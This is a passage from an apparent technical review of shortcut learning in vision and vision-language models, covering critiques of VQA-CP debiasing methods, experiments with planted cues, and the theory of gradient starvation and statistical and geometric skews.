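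The guesser gets no picture as input, but it scored higher than every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Learned-mixin, one of those methods, scored 72.78 on yes/no questions and 14.61 on number questions. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a network uses the picture.

The held-out examples help show whether a network has stopped using a prior or learned to reverse it. A network that had only stopped using the prior should do about equally well on the held-out examples and on the set where the frequencies had been reversed. With a weight of 12, the network scored almost 20 points higher on the yes/no questions in the reversed set, so it seems to have learned to answer against the prior. With a weight of 5, the difference was only about 4 points.

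Two common practices made this hard to notice. First, VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favours settings that exploit the reversal. Clark and colleagues reported choosing the strength of their +H penalty this way. Second, researchers checked in-distribution accuracy by retraining on VQA v2, where opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so there is little to reverse. The network with a weight of 12 lost only 2.7 points when retrained on VQA v2, but 10.5 points when tested without retraining on the held-out examples.

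This criticism does not discredit every method. Teney and colleagues also compared methods trained and tested only on the "other" questions, where guessing is useless. Unshuffling, a method by some of the same researchers, raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 43.33 to 48.06 but lowered it by 0.76 on held-out data. Another of their methods, which learns from counterfactual examples, gained 1.4 points on each. Better use of the picture should raise accuracy on both sets, as the counterfactual method did, though its gains are much smaller than the headline figures.

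The methods have little effect when models are trained on the ordinary VQA v2. Dancette and colleagues retrained UpDown on that dataset with each method, and its score on their counterexamples changed by less than two points.

| Training of UpDown | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 | Counterexamples in VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 |
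| Random pictures | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 |

The same methods had gained between 4 and 16 points on VQA-CP. They may have less effect on the counterexamples partly because most of the mined rules involve objects in the picture, while these methods target only the question. But the question-only network does very badly on the counterexamples, so the language prior points to the wrong answer on most of them. A method that reduced reliance on that prior should have had more effect.

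In a broader comparison, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested seven methods on GQA with the same network and tuning procedure. Their accuracy measure gave rare and common groups of questions equal weight. Ordinary training scored 44.8 and RUBi 24.1. This version of RUBi used labels for groups of questions instead of the question itself, and each method had only one run, but chance is unlikely to account for a 20-point gap. The best method, which needs no group labels and discourages the network from producing extreme output scores, scored 46.9.

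*Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA models.

### Irrelevant visual hints

Other methods aim to make the network rely on the right part of the picture. HINT uses maps of where people looked when they answered a question, and penalises the network if it ranks the importance of regions differently from those maps. SCR uses hints such as people's written explanations, and penalises the network if the right answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Both raised UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, apparently by making it rely on the right regions.

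Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by making the hints wrong. In one condition they inverted the importance scores, so the methods directed the network to irrelevant regions. In two others they used random scores, which stayed fixed in one and changed on every pass through the data in the other. The figures are averages over five runs.

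| Hints | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, the relevance of the hints made no difference. Networks trained on relevant hints and those trained on wrong hints also succeeded and failed on the same questions, with about 90% agreement. Shrestha and colleagues propose that the extra penalty simply disrupts what the network has learned about usual answers. They note as evidence that accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0 to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR.

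They then designed a penalty that uses no visual information. It adds a second term to the loss that pushes the network's score for every answer, including the right one, toward zero. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training set raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1 to 48.9, about as much as the human hints did.

The experiment leaves open whether good hints could help. Relevant hints did make the networks rely somewhat more on relevant regions, but even then, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that poor data have hidden the benefits of such methods. Many training and test questions lack the necessary visual information, and hints matched to objects by position are often wrong. On GQA, matching by position marked an average of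 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6. Cleaner hints are therefore worth testing, but the earlier gains still can't be credited to relevant hints, because they appeared whatever the hints were.

The two critiques share three researchers, and their recommendations fit together. A sound test of a debiasing method would meet at least these conditions:

- The same trained network answers both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions, without retraining in between.
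- The researchers never tune the method on the test set, and they tune the untreated network just as carefully.
- They report accuracy by type of question, or use only questions that guessing cannot answer.
- A control removes the supposed active ingredient, as the random hints did, and small gains hold up over several random seeds.

The results on counterexamples imply another condition, that the method should also help against a regularity its designers did not have in mind.

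### Referring expressions

Akula and colleagues tried two ways to make ViLBERT more sensitive to sentence structure. The first, contrastive training, takes two examples from the same batch and creates mismatches, for instance by pairing one example's picture and target with the other's phrase. The loss compares the correct match with the mismatches. One version of the loss counts every mismatch in the batch, and another counts only the worst one. The second method alternates between training ViLBERT on referring expressions and on GQA questions, with most layers shared between the two tasks. The GQA questions are about relations, such as whether a boy in a red hat is standing next to a yellow bus.

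| Training | RefCOCOg test set | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.63% | 72.00% | 70.90% |
| Contrastive, all mismatches | 83.00% | 70.60% | 72.30% |
| Contrastive, worst mismatch | 82.70% | 70.46% | 73.35% |
| Joint training with GQA | 84.30% | 73.79% | 73.92% |

Contrastive training with the worst mismatch raised accuracy by 2.5 points on the rewritten phrases of Ref-Adv (2020) and lowered it by 0.9 on the ordinary test set. Akula and colleagues attribute the loss to the network giving up biases that the training and test sets share. Their explanation is plausible, but accuracy also fell by 1.5 points on Ref-Hard, whose phrases were selected because people needed the word order to understand them. A network that had got better at using sentence structure should have improved there too. The mismatched phrases came from unrelated examples and usually contained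 different words, so the network could reject most of them without using word order.

Joint training improved results on all three sets, with the largest gain, 3.0 points, on Ref-Adv. This fits the idea that practice with relations makes the network rely less on single words. But joint training also adds a lot of new data, and extra questions that involve no relations might have helped as well. A control trained on such questions would have tested this.

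### Choosing training questions that need the picture

Developers often refine current vision-language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded answers, usually the correct ones, more likely. If the text alone is enough to answer a question, the model can earn the reward while ignoring the picture or video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried removing such questions.

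They first gave models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos.

| | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

From results like these, Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone can answer 40% to 60% of the questions. That range includes questions the models got right by guessing. If Gemini worked out some of the VideoMME answers and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of success, its score of 58% means it worked out about 44%. The models may also have seen some of the benchmark questions in training. Still, many questions plainly don't need the video. One asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the right option is that it becomes more colourful.

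The researchers then applied the same test to Video-R1-260K, a training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. They removed the 30.9% of questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly from the text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710 and tested it with 16, 32 or 64 frames from each video. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks.

| Training data | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
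|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| All questions | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Filtered questions | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The largest reported gain, 6.2 points, is the difference at 64 frames between the model trained on filtered data and the one trained on all the questions. More than half of that difference comes from the model trained on all the questions, which scored lower than the original model. The model trained on filtered data scored 2.3 points higher than the original.

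Differences other than the filter may also have affected the comparison. The full-data scores come from Video-R1, an earlier model trained with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training scored 50.9% at 16 frames, so the supervised stage may have caused much of the damage. Training on a random 69% of the questions with the new recipe would have isolated the filter's effect.

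Two other results make it uncertain that the model improved by relying less on text. On benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video, the trained model gained 2.3, 3.2 and 1.6 points over the original, about the same as on all questions. If it had mainly learned to rely more on the video, it should have gained most on these questions. Stricter filters based on three models also helped little. Keeping 161,000 questions raised average accuracy by another 0.2 to 0.4 points, and keeping 148,000 lowered it, perhaps because the remaining questions varied too little.

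Blind training is a more direct check on what a model learns from pictures. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, replaced every picture in a set of geometry problems with a grey rectangle, trained models on the result, and tested them with the real pictures. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 12.5 percentage points, about half of the 23.8 it gained from training with the pictures. A model with 7 billion parameters achieved nearly four fifths of its gain without them. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, also found that blind training improved accuracy on physics problems with pictures. Some of these gains may come from better reasoning about geometry or physics, which would not be a shortcut. But because models can improve without seeing the pictures, a higher score after training with pictures is weak evidence of better vision.

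Ye and colleagues then built training questions that a model could not answer from text alone. Each shows labelled points on a grid and asks for something such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many come in pairs, as in VQA v2, with the same question but different answers because the point has moved. After training on scenes with 8 and 12 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new scenes with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In each of four runs, training on the same questions without the pictures produced almost none of the gain that came from 30 steps of training with them. When the researchers kept the pictures but added a caption that answered the training question, so that the model could earn the reward without using the pictures, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds.

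## Experiments with planted cues

Natural datasets can always contain a cue that nobody has noticed, so researchers build datasets in which they know both the feature they want a network to use and an easier cue that also predicts the label. They train networks on these data and test them on examples where the cue no longer helps, as in the toy example of stars and moons.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label. For labels *y* of +1 and −1 and a cue *z* whose sign suggests one of them, this is

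$$\rho = P\big(y = \text{sign}(z)\big)$$

A cue's availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. If the background matches the type of bird in 95% of pictures, its predictivity is 0.95 regardless of its size, but a larger background may be more available. Availability has no single formula. Hermann and colleagues use the term for whatever makes a model more likely to use a cue than the cue's predictivity justifies.

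### Equally predictive cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on data in which simple and complex features each determine the label. In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 also determines the class, but its values fall into five alternating bands, so separating the classes takes four thresholds. A random rotation mixes the numbers before training, so the network cannot use the first number directly.

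To find out what the trained networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. Scrambling the simple feature this way reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all 49 complex features left the classifications unchanged and had no visible effect on the scores behind them. A network trained on one simple and 249 complex features behaved the same way. When the researchers left the simple feature out of the training data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough examples and capacity.

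Each picture in a second dataset shows a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. The digit was probably more reliable for them as well as easier to use, since one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached only 95.4% accuracy when classifying the vehicles alone. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate availability from predictivity.

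A network may also retain information that it doesn't use for its answer. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested for this by training a linear classifier to read a feature from a network's internal activations. Their pictures showed shapes in different colours and textures. When colour and shape both determined the label, the classifier could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture determined the label, shape was easier to read.

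The same order, colour before shape before texture, already held in networks with random starting weights, so an untrained network can give some indication of which feature training will favour. The order can differ on other images. Hermann and Lampinen note that networks trained on ImageNet photographs tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, the reverse of the order in their own pictures.

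*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared more cues at once. In the training pictures of simple objects, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them could predict the label. In the test pictures, they varied independently. For example, if small objects, triangles and blue objects belonged to three different classes in training, the label a network gives to a small blue triangle shows which cue it follows.

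Three kinds of network followed colour almost every time. One of them, ResNet20, also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers excluded colour from the competing cues, size became the dominant cue. They also measured how many parameters a version of ResNet20 needed to learn the labels from each cue alone with less than 1% error on the training set, and found that the cues networks preferred needed fewer. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

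On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues together did not account for the networks' accuracy on pictures like those in training, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue. Researchers who plant cues in natural photographs may therefore not know every cue that is there.

Tests in which cues suggest different labels can also exaggerate a preference. A network that gives colour slightly more weight than shape might follow colour whenever the two disagree, even though it uses both on ordinary pictures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this point about tests that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The objection applies less to Shah and colleagues' result, because scrambling the complex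 features left even the networks' scores almost unchanged.

### Less reliable but easier cues

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether networks still prefer an easy cue when it is less reliable than a hard one. If networks preferred it only when the two were equally reliable, the preference would not lower their accuracy on an in-distribution test. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained an easy feature that a network could extract with a single linear layer, and the other half contained a hard feature that required combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did.

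When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the hard one. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 26% of the examples and the hard feature is right in 69% of those, so the best rule would always follow the hard feature. The network could learn the hard feature, because it relied on that feature when the easy one had little predictive value.

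Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case. They added noise to their simple number so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with complex numbers that each allowed 100%. Their networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training set but between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set, and scrambling the noisy number reduced them to chance. The networks had apparently memorised most of the training examples on which the simple cue failed, instead of learning a complex feature that would have handled them. Without the simple cue in the data, the same kinds of network scored 100%. The simple cue therefore lowered accuracy even on an in-distribution test, but someone who saw only a score of 95% might have concluded that the task was noisy.

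In other cases it is harder to say how much use of a cue is too much. If two features are both informative, even an ideal classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is +1 for a model that follows only the cue and −1 for one that follows only the intended feature. To vary availability separately from predictivity, they construct each input *x* from a cue $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$:

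$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the cue more prominent without changing its predictivity.

The intended feature was right 90% of the time. When the planted cue was equally predictive but more prominent, networks relied on it too much. When the cue was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. In one set of tests, the cue was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the intended feature, and the bias toward the cue grew as the researchers added layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

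Linear models may not be immune in every setting. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) trained one on just two numbers, an intended feature of strength $\beta_c$ that always matched the label and a cue of strength $\beta_s$ that matched it with probability *p*. The model's behaviour changed, as the paper's theory predicts, where

$$\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c$$

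A cue that is right 90% of the time crosses this line when it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature. The two results may be compatible, because this experiment tracked how the loss on examples where the cue misleads changed during training, whereas Hermann and colleagues compared trained models with an ideal one.

Hermann and colleagues then ran experiments with pictures. In one, the colour of a circle was the cue and the colour of a square was the intended feature. The image network ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even if it was less predictive. They next trained ResNet-18 on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with the wrong background fell further than an ideal classifier's would have.

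They conclude from this excess reliance that the background is more available than the bird. On its own, this argument is circular, because they define availability by its effect on reliance. They avoid the circularity with a further test, in which enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on pictures with the wrong background.

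Researchers can easily separate a cue's predictivity from its availability when they construct the data, but the two may be harder to separate in measurements on a network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a cue's availability rose when the cue matched the true label more often.

The preference also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a label-predicting pixel to pictures of handwritten digits. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, recognized the digits better than those trained with a newer algorithm called Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. One explanation is that gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, which is the digit in the first case and the pixel in the second, while Muon learns both together.

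The amount of training data also affects which cue a network uses. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The digit's colour was an easy but less reliable cue. A column of pixels at the edge held a highly predictive watermark, but to use it a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns. The researchers predicted that networks would switch from colour to digit shape as the training set grew and, in some settings, from shape to watermark with still more data. They report that the networks did switch in this way.

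More data of the same kind can therefore help a network stop relying on a shortcut if the intended feature predicts the label better than the cue does. It doesn't help in this way when the cue is always right in training, and it can also lead the network to learn a more complicated shortcut.

### Matching numbers in images and captions

A planted cue can also link an image to a text. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, studied contrastive training. In this method, a model turns images and captions into vectors and learns to place each image closer to its own caption than to the others in the same batch. They gave each image a unique number, added it across the top of the image in handwritten digits, and appended the same number to the image's captions. For example, a caption might become "A player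 up to bat in a baseball game 1 0 1 9 9 ...". The rest of the image and caption stayed the same, so a model could still learn to match them by content.

They tested two models on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. They fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained model, and trained the smaller VSE++ from scratch. With the numbers present at test time, both models matched images to captions perfectly. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct caption first for an image without the numbers. The last two columns show attempts to reduce the problem.

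| Model and test set | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and caption reconstruction | With numbers and feature perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing about the content of the pictures. CLIP could already match pictures with captions, but fine-tuning it on data with a perfect cue made it worse at this.

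The digits themselves are unlikely to have caused the damage, for example by covering part of the picture. As a control, Bleeker and colleagues added numbers only to the images or only to the captions, so the numbers couldn't help with matching. CLIP's scores did not fall, and VSE++'s fell only slightly.

The researchers also varied how informative the number was by choosing it at random from a smaller range. If a batch holds 128 pairs and there are eight possible numbers, about 16 pairs share each number, so a model that reads the number still has to use the content to tell those pairs apart. As the range grew, the models did worse on images without numbers. A number that was the same for every pair had no effect on CLIP.

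Caption reconstruction also trains the model to recover the caption's meaning, as represented by a separate language model, from the caption's vector. Feature perturbation alters the features the model uses to tell pairs apart, to encourage it to find others. Reconstruction helped both models, while perturbation helped only CLIP, and neither method restored the accuracy the models had without the numbers. Two years later, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposed what it described as the first known generic solution to networks' preference for simple features.

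### Pretrained models

The effect of a planted cue is harder to isolate in a pretrained model, because the model may already associate the cue with the label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a comparison model. In one task, the label is either "attorney" or "paralegal", and 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the fine-tuning data are men. The comparison model trains on data in which men are equally common in both occupations, which helps separate the effect of the planted association from what the model had already learned.

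Researchers can also insert a cue only at test time. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can distinguish sarcasm, where a caption deliberately clashes with its image, from captions that belong to another image. The researchers added a few words of visible text to examples of the second kind, which should not have made them sarcastic. LLaVA-v1.6-7B's accuracy on these examples fell from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 99.3% to between 76.1% and 88.3%.

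These drops show that the inserted words affected the models' answers, but not which part of their training was responsible. Hiding cues in the sarcastic examples changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy little, but this result is also hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on them was only 19.3% with the cues visible. It may have answered "mismatch" most of the time regardless of the cues.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small language model on a task with a known shortcut. The input lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigns an item to each shape. The model has to output the item assigned to the red shape. Its accuracy was 100% with up to eight shapes, as in training, but averaged 37.2% with more than eight.

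The researchers suspected that the model was finding shapes by their position in the list instead of by their colour. To check, they copied internal activations from a run on an altered list into a run on the original one, arranging the lists so that the two strategies would give different answers. In the final layer, the model relied almost entirely on position.

Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written lists, and later mixed written lists back in. Accuracy on long written lists rose to 69.5%, and the model now matched shapes by colour. They explain that position in a sequence is a poor guide to what an image contains. But image training also exposes the model to longer inputs. Adding meaningless filler to the written lists, without any image training, raised accuracy to 57.5%, more than 60% of the gain from image training. Combining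 filler with images raised it to 83.6%, so the images also seem to contribute.

Released models showed a similar difference. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and the language model it was built from scored 62.6%. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of images, because the later training may also have differed in other ways.

### Cues in the three benchmarks

Planted cues support causal conclusions because researchers can change a cue's strength while keeping the intended feature the same. It is less certain that the cues in VQA, RefCOCOg and the Story Cloze Test are easy in the same sense as planted ones. The experiments themselves define ease in several ways, including the number of thresholds, how well a linear classifier can read a feature from an untrained network, the size of the network needed to learn it, and how prominent it is in the input. Morwani,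 Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why earlier studies relied on partly artificial data.

Scimeca and colleagues judge how easy a cue is by the size of the network needed to learn it, and by that standard the known cues in the three tasks look easy. A lookup table of a question's opening words can exploit the language prior in VQA. The first sieve for RefCOCOg and the style classifier for story endings both do little more than add up weighted features. However, the sieve's features came from a network already trained to recognise objects, which did much of the work of extracting the cue. A proper comparison would also need the size of the smallest network that learns the intended rule, and measuring that would require training data in which no other cue helps.

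The planted cues that won out over a better feature were also more predictive than many of the regularities in the three benchmarks. They were right at least 80% of the time, while regularities such as the more positive tone of right story endings are much weaker. Shah and colleagues tested one simple feature against 249 complex ones, but story endings are nearly the opposite, with many weak cues and one demanding rule. VQA-CP is closer to the planted experiments because some of its language priors are always right in training.

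Some shortcuts in current benchmarks involve more than a single cue. Zhang and colleagues sorted the video questions that models could answer from text alone into four types: hints in the wording, outside knowledge, elimination of implausible options, and cases where the model generated a likely scene that happened to be right. Outside knowledge was the most common type in two of their three benchmarks. For a question about where someone is pouring cooking oil, a model can rule out the sink, the floor and the counter, which leaves the wok. That takes some reasoning about kitchens, so the preference for easily extracted features may not explain the answer.

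## Why minimising training error favours shortcuts

The experiments with planted cues show that networks often prefer an easy cue, but not what in the training procedure causes the preference. Part of the answer is in the quantity that training minimises. For a model *f* and *n* labelled examples, this is the average loss:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The formula depends only on the model's outputs for the training inputs, so any rule with a low average loss will do.

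A model that uses the cue can sometimes reach a lower loss than one that ignores it. For example, if a picture is too dark to show a banana's colour clearly, the language prior makes the answer more predictable. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off between reliance on a cue and in-distribution test loss. In other tasks the intended feature determines every label, as when a bird's body shows whether it is a waterbird. A model could then drive the loss to zero without the cue, so it is less obvious why trained models still use it.

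### A worked example

Suppose that each label *y* is +1 or −1. A cue *s*, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The intended feature *c* always agrees with the label, but it is faint: it equals 0.1 when the label is +1 and −0.1 when the label is −1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each feature a weight and predicts the sign of the sum:

$$f = w_s s + w_c c, \qquad \ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = y f$$

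The quantity *m* is the margin of an example. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the following average over the training examples, where *x* is the value of that weight's feature:

$$\text{push on } w = \text{average of } \frac{y\,x}{1+e^{m}}$$

With both weights at zero, every margin is zero and the denominator is 2. The push on the cue's weight is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.40, and the push on the intended feature's weight is 0.1/2 = 0.05. The first step therefore changes the cue's weight eight times as much, even though the intended feature is more reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* compares the same two quantities in its condition for learning the cue first.

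The table shows how the weights change under gradient descent with a step size of 1. In the last column, the cue is reversed and agrees with the label in only 10% of the examples.

| Steps | Weight on the cue | Weight on the intended feature | Accuracy, cue as in training | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 10% |
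| 10,000 | 1.1 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The model follows the cue until one tenth of the intended feature's weight exceeds the cue's weight, which happens after about 1,000 steps. By then the model gets most examples right with high confidence, so they have little further effect on the weights. The counterexamples, where the cue is wrong, still have a large effect, lowering the cue's weight and raising the intended feature's weight.

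Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process ends. If some linear rule gets every training example right, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never settle. Their direction does settle, on the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the example, this requires

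$$w_s + 0.1\,w_c \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w_s + 0.1\,w_c \ge 1$$

where the second condition comes from the counterexamples. Adding the two shows that $w_c$ must be at least 10, and the smallest solution is $w_s = 0$ and $w_c = 10$. With enough training, the model therefore ignores the cue.

If the cue always agrees with the label in training, the second condition no longer applies. The smallest weights are then 0.99 for the cue and 0.099 for the intended feature. Training accuracy is 100%, but accuracy falls to 10% when the cue reverses. Longer training does not help, because every step changes the two weights in the same ten-to-one ratio.

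### Gradient starvation

The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ in the push falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so an example that the model already gets right because of the cue contributes little to learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

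*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect by the result of training. Let $g_i$ be the strength of feature *i* in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(g_i^2)} < 0$$

which means that a stronger feature *i* leaves the model less responsive to feature *j*. The version of the worked example where the cue never fails shows the effect. Without the cue, the intended feature has to supply the whole margin of 1. With a cue of equal strength, it supplies half, and with the cue ten times as strong, it supplies about 1%.

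The paper's theorem states that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if their learning is coupled, roughly because the same examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes, two slightly coupled features, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters. The researchers also trained an ordinary two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When a small shift of the points let a straight line separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

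*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the gradient starvation paper does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. The paper's theorem concerns the final model, so it supports the claim that features compete more directly than the claim that learning one feature starves others of gradient. Starvation may also be temporary. In the worked example with a 90% cue, the counterexamples keep producing large gradients, and the model eventually learns the intended feature.

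### Few counterexamples, and easy ones

On this account, models should abandon any cue that sometimes fails if the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and training is long enough. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why real models often keep using such cues. They studied only easy tasks, in which the intended feature fully determines the label, the cue takes only two values, and the feature and cue are independent given the label. They found two causes of failure, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

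A geometric skew arises because some examples are harder than others. Suppose that the intended feature has size 1 in most examples but only 0.1 in a few hard ones. Counterexamples to the cue are also few, so a training set may contain no example that is both hard and a counterexample. The maximum-margin conditions are then

$$w_s + 0.1\,w_c \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w_s + w_c \ge 1$$

and the smallest solution has $w_s \approx 0.82$ and $w_c \approx 1.82$. Using the intended feature alone would take a weight of 10, so it is cheaper to let the cue handle the hard examples. Every training example is still right. When the cue reverses, the model gets the easy examples right and the hard ones wrong.

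For the general result, let $N_{\text{all}}$ be the size of the smallest weights that classify all the training examples by the intended features alone, and $N_{\text{min}}$ the corresponding size for the counterexamples alone. With a cue of +1 or −1, the weight on the cue satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{all}}}} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{min}}} - 1$$

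In the example just given, the ratio $N_{\text{min}}/N_{\text{all}}$ is 0.1, so the weight must lie between 0.37 and 9. If the counterexamples are as hard to classify as the whole set, the upper limit is zero and the model ignores the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, for pictures of handwritten digits, $N_{\text{all}}$ grows with the number of training examples. They suspect, but did not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more hard cases.

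With a statistical skew, the first steps of training build up a weight on the cue, and its influence then takes extremely long to remove because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. In the worked example, the cue contributes 28% as much to the prediction as the intended feature does after 10,000 steps, and still 13% as much after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the training time, and that it shrinks more slowly the more reliable the cue is.

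To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each picture, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue, both for digits and for small photographs of objects.

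### Memorising the counterexamples

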